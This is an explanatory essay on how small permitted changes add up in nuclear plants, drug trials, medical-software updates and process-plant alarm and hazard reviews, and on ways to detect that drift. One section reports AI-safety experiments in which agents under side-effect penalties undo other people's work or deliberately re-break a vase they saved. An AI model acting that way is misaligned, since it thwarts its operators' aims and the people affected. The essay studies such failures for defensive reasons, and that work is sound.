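If the cap applies to the plant's total risk, as it appears to, a plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 50,000 could make about 160 full-sized changes before reaching it. A 10% share of the remaining gap would allow a first step 16 times as large. After 22 full steps, the share rule would have used about 90% of the gap and the fixed steps about 14%. The proposal therefore uses up the gap much more slowly than the 10% test when a plant starts well below the cap, but it lets the plant reach the cap. Wallis gave a similar warning in 1999, that a plant's low core damage frequency might gradually rise to the level at which the regulator would have to act.

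An owner could still avoid the need for approval by splitting a modification. One that adds 0.8 in a million to the core damage frequency would need approval, but two that add 0.4 in a million each would not. An overall figure also means that if new equipment makes one accident more likely and another less likely, only the difference counts. The existing guidance, by contrast, does not let an owner compensate for a more frequent accident by reducing its consequences.

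The new route would be optional and cover only accident frequency and equipment malfunctions. The dose conditions would stay in force, as NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains. NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a presentation on the proposal, gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final rule.

In 1999 the NRC refused to use the figures from Regulatory Guide 1.174 here, partly because that guide was for changes its own staff would review. Under the new proposal, owners would apply such figures themselves. They would also have to show that they had preserved safety margins and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). ACRS found little guidance on how to judge either, and recommended that NRC inspectors look closely at the first changes owners approve this way.

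### Gaining margin by recalculation

An owner can also gain margin without changing the plant, because the dose and the risk are both calculated. Suppose the calculated fuel-handling dose is 70 rem, 5 rem below the guideline. A new calculation method gives 40 rem for the same equipment, which increases the margin from 5 rem to 35. The owner can now add 26 rem in one change and 9 in the next.

Under the 1999 rule, an owner needs approval to change a calculation method described in the safety report, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. The 2026 proposal would relax this restriction for owners with a programme for testing their models against evidence and estimating the models' errors. Once the NRC had approved the programme for a type of calculation, the owner could adopt new methods that met the programme's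 criteria.

If the new method is more accurate, it provides the reduction in uncertainty that Wallis wanted before anyone used up margin. Older methods often include cautious assumptions to cover what engineers did not know, and better data can justify removing some of them. But if the new figure is lower only because someone dropped a cautious assumption without better evidence, the owner gains 30 rem of room even though the plant's real margin has not changed.

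## What each change is measured from

A nuclear plant's owner measures each change from the latest calculated dose, so a lower figure gives the owner room for new changes. Budgets for setpoint changes share this weakness because their reference can also move. Once a controller has used up its budget, staff may "reset" it, a word used for two opposite practices. They may move the setting back to its original value (a return to reference), or leave it where it is and make it the new reference (re-basing), so that earlier changes no longer count. Both practices restore the full budget, but only a return to reference undoes the earlier changes.

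### One budget, reset in two ways

Suppose a reactor starts at 60 °C and its controller may move the setpoint at most 3 °C from the reference. The controller always raises the setpoint as far as it can, and staff reset the 3 °C allowance at the end of each period, such as a shift or a month.

| What staff do after each period | Highest setting in ten periods | Highest setting with a fixed range limit of 70 °C |
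|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63 °C | 63 °C |
| Return the setting to 60 °C | 63 °C | 63 °C |
| Make the present setting the reference | 90 °C | 70 °C, in the fourth period |

Re-basing turns the budget into a rate limit of 3 °C per period, which merely delays the reactor's arrival at 70 °C.

Returning to the reference setting also has drawbacks. It doesn't undo wear, so ten spells at 63 °C can do more damage than one. It also disturbs the plant, so it should stay within the step limit like any other move. And if there was a good reason for the new setting, such as colder feed, the plant loses the benefit. In the Korean air-handling trial, software restored the original setpoint after every run, but no benefit was lost because nobody needed to keep a test setting.

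### As-found and as-left values

Nuclear plants routinely return their trip settings to a reference value. Safety instruments drift, so technicians periodically test each channel (the sensor and electronics behind a trip) and record the as-found value, at which it would trip. They then adjust the channel if necessary and record the as-left value.

Many plants' licences used to require action only if a test found the trip setting past a fixed "allowable value". Plants often had their own procedures for resetting the trip to its intended value, but these were not part of the licence. In 2006 the NRC set out a stricter position in Regulatory Issue Summary 2006-17. TSTF-493, model licence wording from the reactor owners' Technical Specifications Task Force, makes this reset a licence requirement. After each test, technicians must leave the channel within a small as-left tolerance of its nominal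 setting, or the plant must declare the channel inoperable, meaning it no longer counts as working protection.

What happens during a test depends on the as-found value:

1. If it is within the as-left tolerance, technicians only record it.
2. If it is outside that tolerance but within a wider as-found tolerance, they reset the channel.
3. If it is outside the as-found tolerance but not past the allowable value, they also have to check that the channel is working properly before they return it to service.
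4. If it is past the allowable value, the channel is inoperable until they have reset and evaluated it.

The as-found tolerance applies in both directions. A trip point that has drifted far in the safe direction poses no immediate danger, but the instrument may be failing.

### Six years of drift

Suppose a channel should trip at 100 °C, its allowable value is 104.5 °C, and the plant's safety analysis assumes that the trip acts by 105.5 °C. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) gives an example in which the manufacturer specifies a drift of 0.25% of span every six months and the instrument runs 24 months between calibrations. If the span is 200 °C and all the drift is upward, the trip point rises by 2 °C between calibrations.

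| Time of test | As-found value if technicians always return the trip to 100 °C | As-found value if they act only above 104.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 102 °C | 102 °C |
| 4 years | 102 °C | 104 °C |
| 6 years | 102 °C | 106 °C |

In the right-hand column, the channel passes its test at four years. That test showed only that the trip would have worked that day. Eighteen months later the trip point drifts past 105.5 °C, and for the last six months before the next test the trip would act too late. If technicians reset the trip point to 100 °C after every test, it never rises above 102 °C, or 102.5 °C if they may leave it half a degree high.

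The as-found tolerance can give an earlier warning. NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a review of one manufacturer's method, gives the formula

as-found tolerance = √(A² + C² + D²),

where A is the instrument's accuracy, C the calibration error and D the expected drift. Leaving out D gives the as-left tolerance. Engineers have disagreed about whether to treat D as steady or random drift, which here makes it 2 °C or 1 °C. The industry standard that the NRC endorsed in 2021 treats the smaller figure as the cautious choice for a test tolerance, because a wide tolerance could hide a fault. For the safety margin, the larger figure is the cautious one. If A and C together come to 0.5 °C and D is 1 °C, the as-found tolerance is about 1.1 °C. The channel in the table would then fall outside it at the first test.

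A channel that drifts upward by 1 °C between tests would stay within this tolerance. NRC guidance lets technicians compare the as-found value with either the nominal setting or the previous as-left value. If nobody reset the channel, the previous as-left value would rise with the drift, and the channel could pass that comparison at every test until it reached the allowable value. The requirement to reset prevents this by keeping every as-left value close to the nominal setting.

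The industry did not share the NRC's concern about the old practice, and TSTF describes the new wording as a compromise. TSTF also argues for wide as-left tolerances on the grounds that technicians adjust the instrument less often, which makes its long-term drift easier to see if somebody tracks the difference between each as-found value and the previous as-left value.

### The edge of the band at Oyster Creek

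Recalibrating an instrument to its reference setting can also leave it too close to its limit. NRC's *Evaluation of Instrument Setpoints During Modifications* (1989), which reported the one-way drift at Indian Point 2, describes a late-1988 inspection at Oyster Creek in New Jersey. The plant had replaced some pressure switches with an analogue trip system, but its engineers had chosen margins arbitrarily and had not accounted for every source of error. If technicians left a channel at the upper edge of its calibration band, the trip point could therefore drift past the licence limit undetected. The plant's owner identified several instrument loops with a history of exceeding their limits.

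In the example above, a calibration band of ±2 °C would let technicians leave the trip at 102 °C, and two years later it would be at 104 °C. The next calibration would bring it back inside the same band, so the error from the band would stay at 2 °C rather than build up from test to test. An engineer can allow for that error by including the band in the margin. At Oyster Creek, the margins did not reliably cover such errors.

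### Drugs that are nearly as good as the last one

Medicine has its own form of re-basing. When a good treatment exists, researchers often run a non-inferiority trial to check whether a new one is worse by more than a set margin. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) examines bio-creep, which can occur when each new drug is slightly worse than the one before. After enough trials, researchers might declare a useless or harmful drug effective.

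Suppose the original drug helps 60% of patients, a placebo helps 30%, and the margin is five percentage points. If each new drug is four points worse than its predecessor, the eighth new drug helps only 28%, fewer than the placebo.

Such a run is unlikely because a trial has to rule out a loss as large as the margin, and chance variation makes that hard for a drug that is nearly that much worse. A trial large enough to pass an equally good drug 90% of the time would pass one that is four points worse only about 10% of the time. In simulations, Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that bio-creep was rare unless the comparison drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. An antibiotic's effect could change this way as bacteria become resistant. Most plants require no equivalent of the trial before a controller makes each half-degree move.

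*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, describes a common regulatory aim of preserving at least half of the comparison drug's effect. If researchers applied that aim only to each drug's immediate predecessor, the third successor could have an eighth of the original benefit. This is the same pattern as the NRC's 10% test, except that each step can remove 50% of what remains.

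*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns that bio-creep can also affect devices when researchers test new stents or valves only against the previous generation. Many of these trials allowed a relative margin above 1.5. If each generation had 1.5 times as many bad outcomes as the last, the third successor would have 3.4 times as many as the original.

As one remedy, *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the older trials that compared the existing drug with a placebo. Researchers can then see how much of the original benefit a new drug might lose.

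### Updates to medical software

Software is easier to change than a drug, so successive changes can come much faster. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting makers of machine-learning medical software agree on an update procedure in advance and then release updates without a separate review of each. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked what rule such a procedure should use.

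They simulated software that classifies patients as sick or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 0.05 and at least one improved. The policies differed mainly in which earlier version they compared it with:

- "Baseline" compares each update with the first version.
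- "Reset" compares it with the last approved version, which is re-basing.
- "BAC", short for bad approval count, compares it with every version approved so far.
- "BABR", short for bad approval and benchmark ratios, makes the same comparisons but can test more generously after finding a version that is clearly better than the previous best.

In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 0.025 worse and the other 0.0125 better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before, but each pair of updates left both measures 0.0125 lower. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

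| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement and decline |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 |

Reset did badly in the steady decline, when specificity also fell from 0.787 to 0.719. But Baseline did worst of the four updating policies when the proposals rose and fell. The first version was poor, so later versions could lose much of their gains and still compare well with it. A plant could have the same problem if engineers improved its margin and a controller then used up the improvement, while the guard still measured change from the original setting.

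BAC avoids both problems. Apart from statistical errors, a new version cannot be more than 0.05 below the best earlier version on either measure. The equivalent in a plant would be to measure each change from the most cautious setting engineers have ever approved. That reference moves only towards safety, which could discourage owners from making improvements. Some nuclear companies made this complaint about the 10% test.

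Feng and colleagues proved that BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals in a window of time. They set the limit at 0.2 for a window of 15 rounds. An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. BAC tests each update against earlier versions, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. A bad update is therefore approved only if it passes a test it should fail. The significance level of the tests caps the probability of this for each update, and the caps for all updates in the window total 0.2 or less. Ten such windows could still produce two bad approvals on average. If the window never ended, BAC would gradually use up its allowance for error and approve very little.

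BABR limits bad approvals relative to the number of new benchmarks, versions that tests have shown to be better than the previous benchmark. Counting benchmarks instead of approvals stops a manufacturer from improving its ratio by alternating between two similar versions.

The stricter policies were slower to approve good updates. When every proposal was 0.04 better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.753 with BAC, 0.757 with BABR, 0.771 with Reset, and 0.790 when everything was approved.

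The guarantees also assume that patients and data stay much the same. In a simulation where the better version depended on the date, bad updates looked good at certain times, and BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, whereas keeping the first version would have given 0.773. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) repeats that such guarantees need data from the same distribution over the whole period, which an ageing plant does not provide.

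### The last cleared device

Many medical devices can be sold in the US only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears the manufacturer's 510(k) notification. The manufacturer may then make several smaller changes without another submission, but must compare the changed device each time with the most recently cleared version, so the reference stays the same until the FDA clears a new one. Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the manufacturer must make a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

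A manufacturer therefore can't justify a fifth change by comparing it only with the fourth. AGG's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, a law firm's summary, adds that manufacturers should assess multiple changes separately and together. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) also makes manufacturers responsible for evaluating software changes together with other changes. This should catch some combinations that separate reviews would miss.

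These rules are more lenient toward changes that return to the reference. Under the 2016 draft of the software guidance, a change made only to restore the last cleared specifications would most likely not need a new submission, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

To get a medical device cleared, the manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Each cleared device can then be the reference for the next, so a long series of clearances can add up to a large change. But the manufacturer cannot change the reference on its own, and each new reference has had an outside review.

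### Baselines for an AI agent's side effects

Researchers in AI safety face a similar choice of reference when they try to stop an agent from causing needless damage while it does a task. One method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

reward − β × (distance from a baseline).

β sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines: the starting state, the state if the agent had never acted, and the state if it had skipped only its latest action.

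Suppose an agent raises a reactor's temperature from 350 K in ten steps of 0.5 K, and an operator raises it by another 2 K during the same period. The reactor ends at 357 K.

| Baseline | Compared with | Change counted after the tenth step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 350 K | 7 K |
| Inaction | 352 K | 5 K |
| Stepwise inaction | 356.5 K | 0.5 K |

The starting-state baseline counts the operator's 2 K against the agent, so the agent has a reason to undo the operator's work. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a goal square, but under two of the three distance measures they tested, it took the dish off the belt to keep the customer from eating it. (The third measure gave the maximum penalty whatever the agent did, so interfering gained it nothing.)

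The inaction baseline counts only the agent's own effect, which is 5 K here. But it can give the agent a reason to undo its good work. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so most versions of the penalty counted the intact vase as a deviation. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent that had saved a plant from a shutdown could have a similar reason to let the shutdown happen.

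The stepwise baseline avoided both problems in these simulations because it penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. It needs an addition to catch delayed harm, such as when the agent puts a vase on a belt that will drop it later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing with what would happen if it skipped the action and did nothing. They illustrate a remaining flaw with an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in it.

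A more basic weakness of the stepwise baseline for creep is that it resets after every action. It penalizes the agent for each half-degree step but never for the full 5 K. The penalties add up, but each applies only once, so their total may be small compared with the lasting gain from a hotter reactor. The starting-state baseline keeps penalizing the agent for the full 5 K as long as the reactor stays at the higher temperature. That makes the starting state a better reference for a plant's setpoints, provided that the guard also has a record of which changes the operators made.

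The penalty's effect also depends on how it measures distance from the baseline. One common measure depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, so once the agent has broken one vase for good, breaking a hundred adds no further penalty. If an agent had taken one irreversible step in a plant, the penalty would give it no reason to avoid the next. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent can no longer reach, so the penalty grows with the damage. They tested this in tiny grid worlds, and they say the exact calculation is impractical in anything more complex.

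### When a new reference is justified

A plant should sometimes adopt a new reference because the old one is no longer good. At Dresden 3 in Illinois, inspectors found in 1985 that staff had replaced mechanical instruments with electronic ones and set them to the old trip values. According to the NRC, the new instruments drifted more and responded more slowly, and nobody had analysed how this affected the margin, so the staff did not know whether the old values still gave the same protection.

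NRC rules show what a proper re-basing can require. Under one option in TSTF-493, an owner can change trip settings without asking the NRC each time, but the NRC must first approve the method for calculating them. The method has to bound random errors at a 95% probability with 95% confidence and treat errors that go in one direction separately. Each change must also pass the tests in section 50.59, and the owner has to keep the data and analysis for inspectors. Any change that does not follow the approved method needs the NRC's approval.

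The owner can include operating history in the analysis if they explain how they organise and analyse the data. Years of as-found and as-left values measure drift directly and could show that it is worse than expected. The NRC accepts such records as support for longer intervals between calibrations. Years without an accident are much weaker evidence, because a trip that has never had to act could have drifted far without anyone noticing.

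For software, Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between. A plant could do the same with setpoints. Suppose the reactor that becomes unstable on its fourteenth half-degree step has a budget of 3 K and has run at 353 K for a year. An engineer proposes to make 353 K the new reference. The year without trouble gives little support for the change, because a steady temperature doesn't show that this reactor is stable.

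A new calculation at 353 K would give a stability margin of 2.84 K. Each degree of increase removes up to 1 K of that margin, so the engineer could justify a new reference at 353 K with a budget of 2.5 K, enough for five more half-degree steps, to 355.5 K. Granting the old 3 K budget again would take the reactor to 356 K, and granting it once more would take it to 359 K, past the point where it becomes unstable.

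## Comparing the plant with a fixed baseline

A guard can block only the changes that someone sends through it. It can't block deposits building up in a cooling jacket, or a change to an alarm limit made from another console. To find such changes afterwards, staff have to compare the plant's current state with a baseline, a record of how the plant used to be or was meant to be.

Subtracting the baseline value from the current one is enough for a setpoint, because the control system stores the exact value. Measured quantities are harder to compare because they scatter, and the scatter can hide a small lasting change for months.

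The example reactor is held at 350 K with coolant 8 K colder. The controller compensates for deposits by making the coolant colder, so the temperature gap between reactor and coolant is the quantity to watch. Suppose the gap's daily averages vary independently around 8.0 K with a standard deviation of 0.3 K. Deposits then cut heat transfer by just under 4%, and the true average gap rises to 8.3 K and stays there.

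### Judging each reading alone

Walter Shewhart devised the oldest control chart in the 1920s. It compares each reading with fixed limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the baseline. Here the limits are 7.1 and 8.9 K. By chance alone, 0.27% of readings fall outside them, which gives about one false alarm every 370 days.

After the deposits form, the upper limit is still two standard deviations above the new average. Only about 2.3% of readings exceed it, so the chart takes 44 days on average to raise an alarm. Two weeks of readings slightly above 8.0 K don't raise one, because the chart doesn't combine readings. Many plants add rules about runs of readings on one side of the baseline, which shorten the time to an alarm but cause more false alarms.

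### Adding up the differences

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does combine them. For a rise, the recursion is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − μ₀ − k),

where xₙ is the latest reading, μ₀ the baseline and k an allowance, usually half the shift worth detecting. The sum starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. Without a shift, the allowance keeps pulling the sum back to zero. After a shift larger than k, the sum tends to climb. A second sum, with the signs reversed, looks for a fall.

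Here k is 0.15 K (half a standard deviation) and h is 1.5 K (five standard deviations), so each day's reading adds its excess over 8.15 K to the cumulative sum. In the series below, the shift comes on day 4. The last column is a weighted average, explained after the table.

| Day | Gap (K) | CUSUM (K), alarm above 1.5 | Weighted average (K), alarm above 8.194 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 0 | 7.990 |
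| 2 | 8.2 | 0.05 | 8.011 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 0 | 7.990 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 0.25 | 8.031 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 0.20 | 8.038 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 0.65 | 8.094 |
| 7 | 8.3 | 0.80 | 8.115 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 1.15 | 8.153 |
| 9 | 7.9 | 0.90 | 8.128 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 1.15 | 8.155 |
| 11 | 8.4 | 1.40 | 8.180 |
| 12 | 8.3 | **1.55** | 8.192 |
| 13 | 8.4 | 1.80 | **8.212** |

No reading comes near 8.9 K, but the CUSUM raises an alarm on day 12, the ninth day after the shift. The sum was last at zero on day 3, so an engineer should look for a cause around day 4.

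The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) smooths the readings instead. Each day,

new average = 0.1 × latest reading + 0.9 × old average.

An exponentially weighted moving average gives the latest reading a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. This average scatters only 23% as much as single readings, so its alarm limits can be much tighter. Here it raises an alarm one day after the CUSUM.

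Douglas Montgomery's textbook *Introduction to Statistical Quality Control* gives average times to detection for all three charts at the settings used above. Its EWMA figures come from Lucas and Saccucci (1990).

| Shift (standard deviations) | Each reading alone | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 31 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
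| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The CUSUM and EWMA charts detect small shifts about four or five times faster than the Shewhart chart, and they give fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for large jumps, so a plant can reasonably run it alongside one of the others. These figures assume independent readings and an exactly known baseline. Plant readings taken a minute apart are far from independent, and charting them without correction would produce many more false alarms.

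### A baseline that follows the plant

Some monitoring systems keep recalculating the baseline from recent data, so staff don't have to update it whenever the season or the feed changes. But this also builds slow drift into the baseline.

Suppose deposits widen the temperature gap by 0.005 K a day, and the system compares each reading with the average of the previous 30 days. Those earlier readings are 15.5 days old on average, so the baseline is 15.5 × 0.005, or about 0.08 K, below the current gap.

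| Day | True gap (K) | Above the fixed baseline (K) | Above the 30-day average (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 180 | 8.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 365 | 9.83 | 1.83 | 0.08 |

The values in the last column never grow, however long the drift continues. They are also smaller than the CUSUM's allowance of 0.15 K, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero and would trigger an alarm only by chance. With the fixed 8.0 K as the baseline, and ignoring scatter, the CUSUM would trigger an alarm on day 55. By day 365 the reactor's stability margin has shrunk from 4.7 to 2.9 K.

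A moving baseline can also hide a sudden shift. After the 0.3 K jump in the earlier example, the 30-day average immediately starts moving toward the new level. Without scatter, the CUSUM would climb to 1.2 K, short of its threshold, and then fall as the average continued to approach that level.

In general the lag is the daily drift times (W + 1)/2 for a window of W days. A one-year window would show a difference of about 0.9 K, but it would be slow to adjust to a legitimate change. A plant can keep the convenience of a short window by also comparing the moving baseline with the original one. If an engineer had to explain any difference above 0.5 K, this drift would come up for explanation after about 116 days. (The EWMA avoids the problem in the earlier table because its limits are fixed around 8.0 K. Used as the baseline itself, it would absorb drift too.)

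### Live settings and approved settings

Alarm limits don't vary at random, but a large plant has thousands of them, and people can change them without telling anyone. The International Society of Automation's standard *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, covers managing alarms throughout their life. Under it, a plant reviews its alarms and records the approved settings and the reasons for them in a master alarm database.

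exida's *Alarm System Auditing and Enforcement*, an article from a company that sells such a database, describes the comparison. Software reads the live settings from the control system, lists those that differ from the database, and shows the list to staff. They can then correct the database or restore the approved value. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging plant data, quotes the international alarm standard's term for automatic checking and restoring, which is "enforcement".

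According to exida, an alarm has more than ten attributes, and reading all of them loads the network and can add licence fees. Routine audits therefore often check only the limit, the priority and whether the alarm is switched on. Such an audit would miss a lengthened time delay, which could weaken the warning.

Some mismatches are legitimate. Yokogawa's *Alarm Master Database (Exaquantum/AMD)*, a page about a similar product, describes several approved limits for one alarm, for use in different operating modes. When the software enforces limits, it restores the one designated as the master value. This could be the wrong limit if the plant is running in another mode, so someone should check the mode first.

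The database also has to be good enough to restore from. The Pipeline & Gas Journal (2016) reports that a full alarm review can involve tens of thousands of changes, and that many pipelines use a collection of spreadsheets as their database. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) warns that even a good alarm system can deteriorate if nobody enforces a policy on changes. exida gives no figures for how many mismatches these audits find, so the audits' benefit is hard to judge from its account.

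The comparison is a good way to catch changes that bypassed review, but it doesn't detect creep through approved changes. If engineers updated the database after each of the three approved changes that raised the temperature limit from 340 to 346 K, an audit would find no discrepancy. To detect the 6 K increase, engineers have to keep dated copies of the database and compare the current one with the first. This requires few extra tools, since the software that compares two lists of settings can also compare two versions of the same list.

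### A hazard study for creeping change

Software can compare only what a plant records as data, so plants rely on people to review everything else using drawings. The usual method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team takes each section of the plant in turn and asks what would cause deviations such as "no flow" or "reverse flow", and what would follow. *Revalidation Is Not Renewal*, by the consultancy Safety Solutions, says plants commonly repeat or update the study every five years, and warns that small changes can add up to a large change in that time.

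*A Work Process for Revalidating LOPAs and Other Risk Analyses* (2011) gives catching cumulative change as one of the aims of these updates. But a repeated HAZOP can miss it. Chemical Processing's *Take The Right Steps With Hazard Assessments* gives the example of a trip that acts more often because of a subtle change in the equipment. The change doesn't appear on the drawing, so a team working through the drawing has no reason to discuss it.

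The Health and Safety Laboratory therefore developed a creeping change hazard identification study, or CCHAZID, for the Energy Institute, a professional body. *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) describes a workshop where engineers, managers, operators and maintenance staff respond to keywords about equipment, process, workforce and ageing. The team records what has changed, what could go wrong and who will follow it up. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) suggests allowing one day for a study, compared with several days or weeks to update a HAZOP.

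The developers tried their method at a gas-fired power station, an onshore gas terminal and an offshore gas storage facility. At the power station, the team found that an ageing steam dump was being used more often than its designers had intended. Although the gas terminal had recently updated its HAZOP, the team still found problems there during the workshop, some caused by changes made to solve other problems. Across the three sites, the teams also found out-of-date drawings, missing rules for overriding trips, and a study that had stalled when the person doing it moved to another post.

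The workshops brought up neglected matters, which is useful for a day's work, but these findings don't show how much the workshops missed. Goff and Holroyd report no trial in which another team studied the same plant by a different method. They also stopped scoring the risks after two pilots because the scores added little.

The energy company E.ON later adapted the study for its British sites. *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards* (Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the pilot. Heat from a boiler kept setting off a fire detector, so staff moved the detector further away on its manufacturer's advice. That stopped the false trips, but the detector might now miss a real fire. The team asked for an independent assessment of the new position.

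E.ON's version can miss creep that happens through approved changes. If a change had been through management of change, the team didn't discuss it further, because it assumed the review had dealt with the risk. A separate prompt about large numbers of changes partly addresses this. One boiler system had been through many changes, all approved, and the team recommended updating its HAZOP to consider them together.

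The team also looked back only five years, because people could be expected to remember that far. E.ON plans to repeat the study every five years, which would reset the baseline each time if each team again looks back only that far. With a dated list of original values, teams would not have to rely on memory.

### Delta HAZOP

Delta HAZOP starts from records of change instead of keywords. The team collects everything that has changed since the last HAZOP, including approved modifications, staffing, procedures, near misses and trends in operating data, and checks whether the earlier study's assumptions still hold. IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024) gives the example of a safety device that the earlier team expected to act at most once a year and that now acts every month. If such a device fails once in 100 demands, it would fail when needed about once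 in eight years instead of once in a century.

The best-documented case comes from ExxonMobil's site at Fawley in England. *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* (Kenny, 2019) describes a review of towers with relief valves that open to the atmosphere, like the tower that overflowed at Texas City. An earlier assessment had rated the risk of overfilling as low, partly because a high-level alarm would warn the operators.

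The review team found that the worst-affected alarm had gone off 14 times since that assessment, a sharp increase on earlier years. Trouble with the steam supply was now shutting the unit down two or three times a year, and the level often ran high during the restarts. The alarm's sensor was also low enough on the tower to set off the alarm within the normal measuring range, so operators could get used to hearing it. The interval between tests of the alarm had grown from a few months to three or four years.

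These facts were all available, but nobody had compared them with the old assessment. The extra restarts made the hazard about ten times as frequent as the assessment had assumed, and the team could no longer count on operators responding to the alarm during a restart. The team therefore raised the risk to medium. The unit had eight similar towers, so the study recorded eight medium risks.

Kenny reports that Delta HAZOP halves the time spent in review meetings, though preparation takes longer. The first two Delta HAZOPs at Fawley produced about half as many comments as expected from a full HAZOP, but more of them concerned significant risks. The comparison is with similar units rather than with a full HAZOP of the same unit, and eight of the medium risks came from a single discovery. The case is good evidence that operating data can overturn an old assumption, but weaker evidence that Delta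 HAZOP generally finds more than a full study.

The IChemE guidance adds little independent support, because it draws heavily on Kenny's paper and lists him as its sponsor. *It All Adds up*, a 2022 conference paper, suggests that a Delta HAZOP might have helped to uncover the changes behind the contaminated aviation fuel in Australia. That is plausible, but the cause was already known when the paper made this suggestion.

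Kenny also acknowledges that the method misses hazards the earlier team missed. He recommends alternating it with full HAZOPs, and starting only after a unit has had at least two full HAZOPs. Under the IChemE guidance, a site needs one good HAZOP from the plant's operating life and can then do several Delta HAZOPs in a row, if it checks each time that the method is still suitable. Alternation is safer against creep, because several Delta HAZOPs in a row can also shift the baseline. Both versions partly guard against this by including a check on whether the plant is still within its design envelope.

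At Fawley, the team reviewed the paperwork for new changes, except those to alarm setpoints. Leaving those out saves time, since there may be thousands, but somebody else then has to add up how far the alarm limits have moved. Kerin notes in *Delta Force* that many jurisdictions have accepted the method, but advises sites to ask their regulator before substituting it for a HAZOP.

### When the baseline is wrong

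All these comparisons depend on a correctly recorded baseline. Gyenes describes a refinery where a pipe connection failed in June 2000 and the escaping vapour caught fire. Someone had fitted the connection incorrectly in the 1950s, insulation then hid it, and nobody corrected the drawings. Later modifications left the pipework poorly supported, and 19 attempted start-ups in the 11 weeks before the fire strained it further. Comparing the current drawings with the old ones would not have revealed the fault, because both were wrong, so someone would have had to look under the insulation to find it.

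Plant records are often out of date, and Goff and colleagues list control diagrams that don't match the installed system among the usual problems offshore. The IChemE guidance tells sites to check a sample of drawings against the plant before choosing a Delta HAZOP. In its worked example of a water-treatment plant, about 10% of the spot checks find a mismatch, all of them minor, such as missing drain points. If the checks find significant unrecorded changes, the guidance advises against the method, since the plant's management of change has probably failed as well.

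A small error in a statistical baseline can also make false alarms more frequent. If engineers estimate the reactor's normal gap from 25 daily readings, the estimate will typically be off by 0.06 K. An error of that size in the wrong direction cuts the CUSUM's average time between false alarms from 465 days to about 190. Collecting 100 readings would halve the typical error, provided the gap didn't drift during that time.

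Legitimate changes cause false alarms even when the baseline was right. Suppose managers approve a more concentrated feed that releases 10% more heat. The temperature gap has to widen to 8.8 K, and if the readings had no scatter, the CUSUM would raise an alarm on the third day even though the cooling jacket is clean. If this happens with every new feed, operators will stop taking the chart seriously or ask for a baseline that adjusts itself.

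A better remedy is to use the feed to calculate the expected gap, then chart the difference between the expected and measured gaps. The chart then responds to deposits and not to the feed. But the new feed has also cut the stability margin from 4.7 to 3.9 K, and the corrected chart no longer shows this reduction. The engineers therefore need a separate record of the margin, measured from the original design, even when they have good reason to move the chart's reference.

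## Whether an AI controller could leave the design basis by permitted steps

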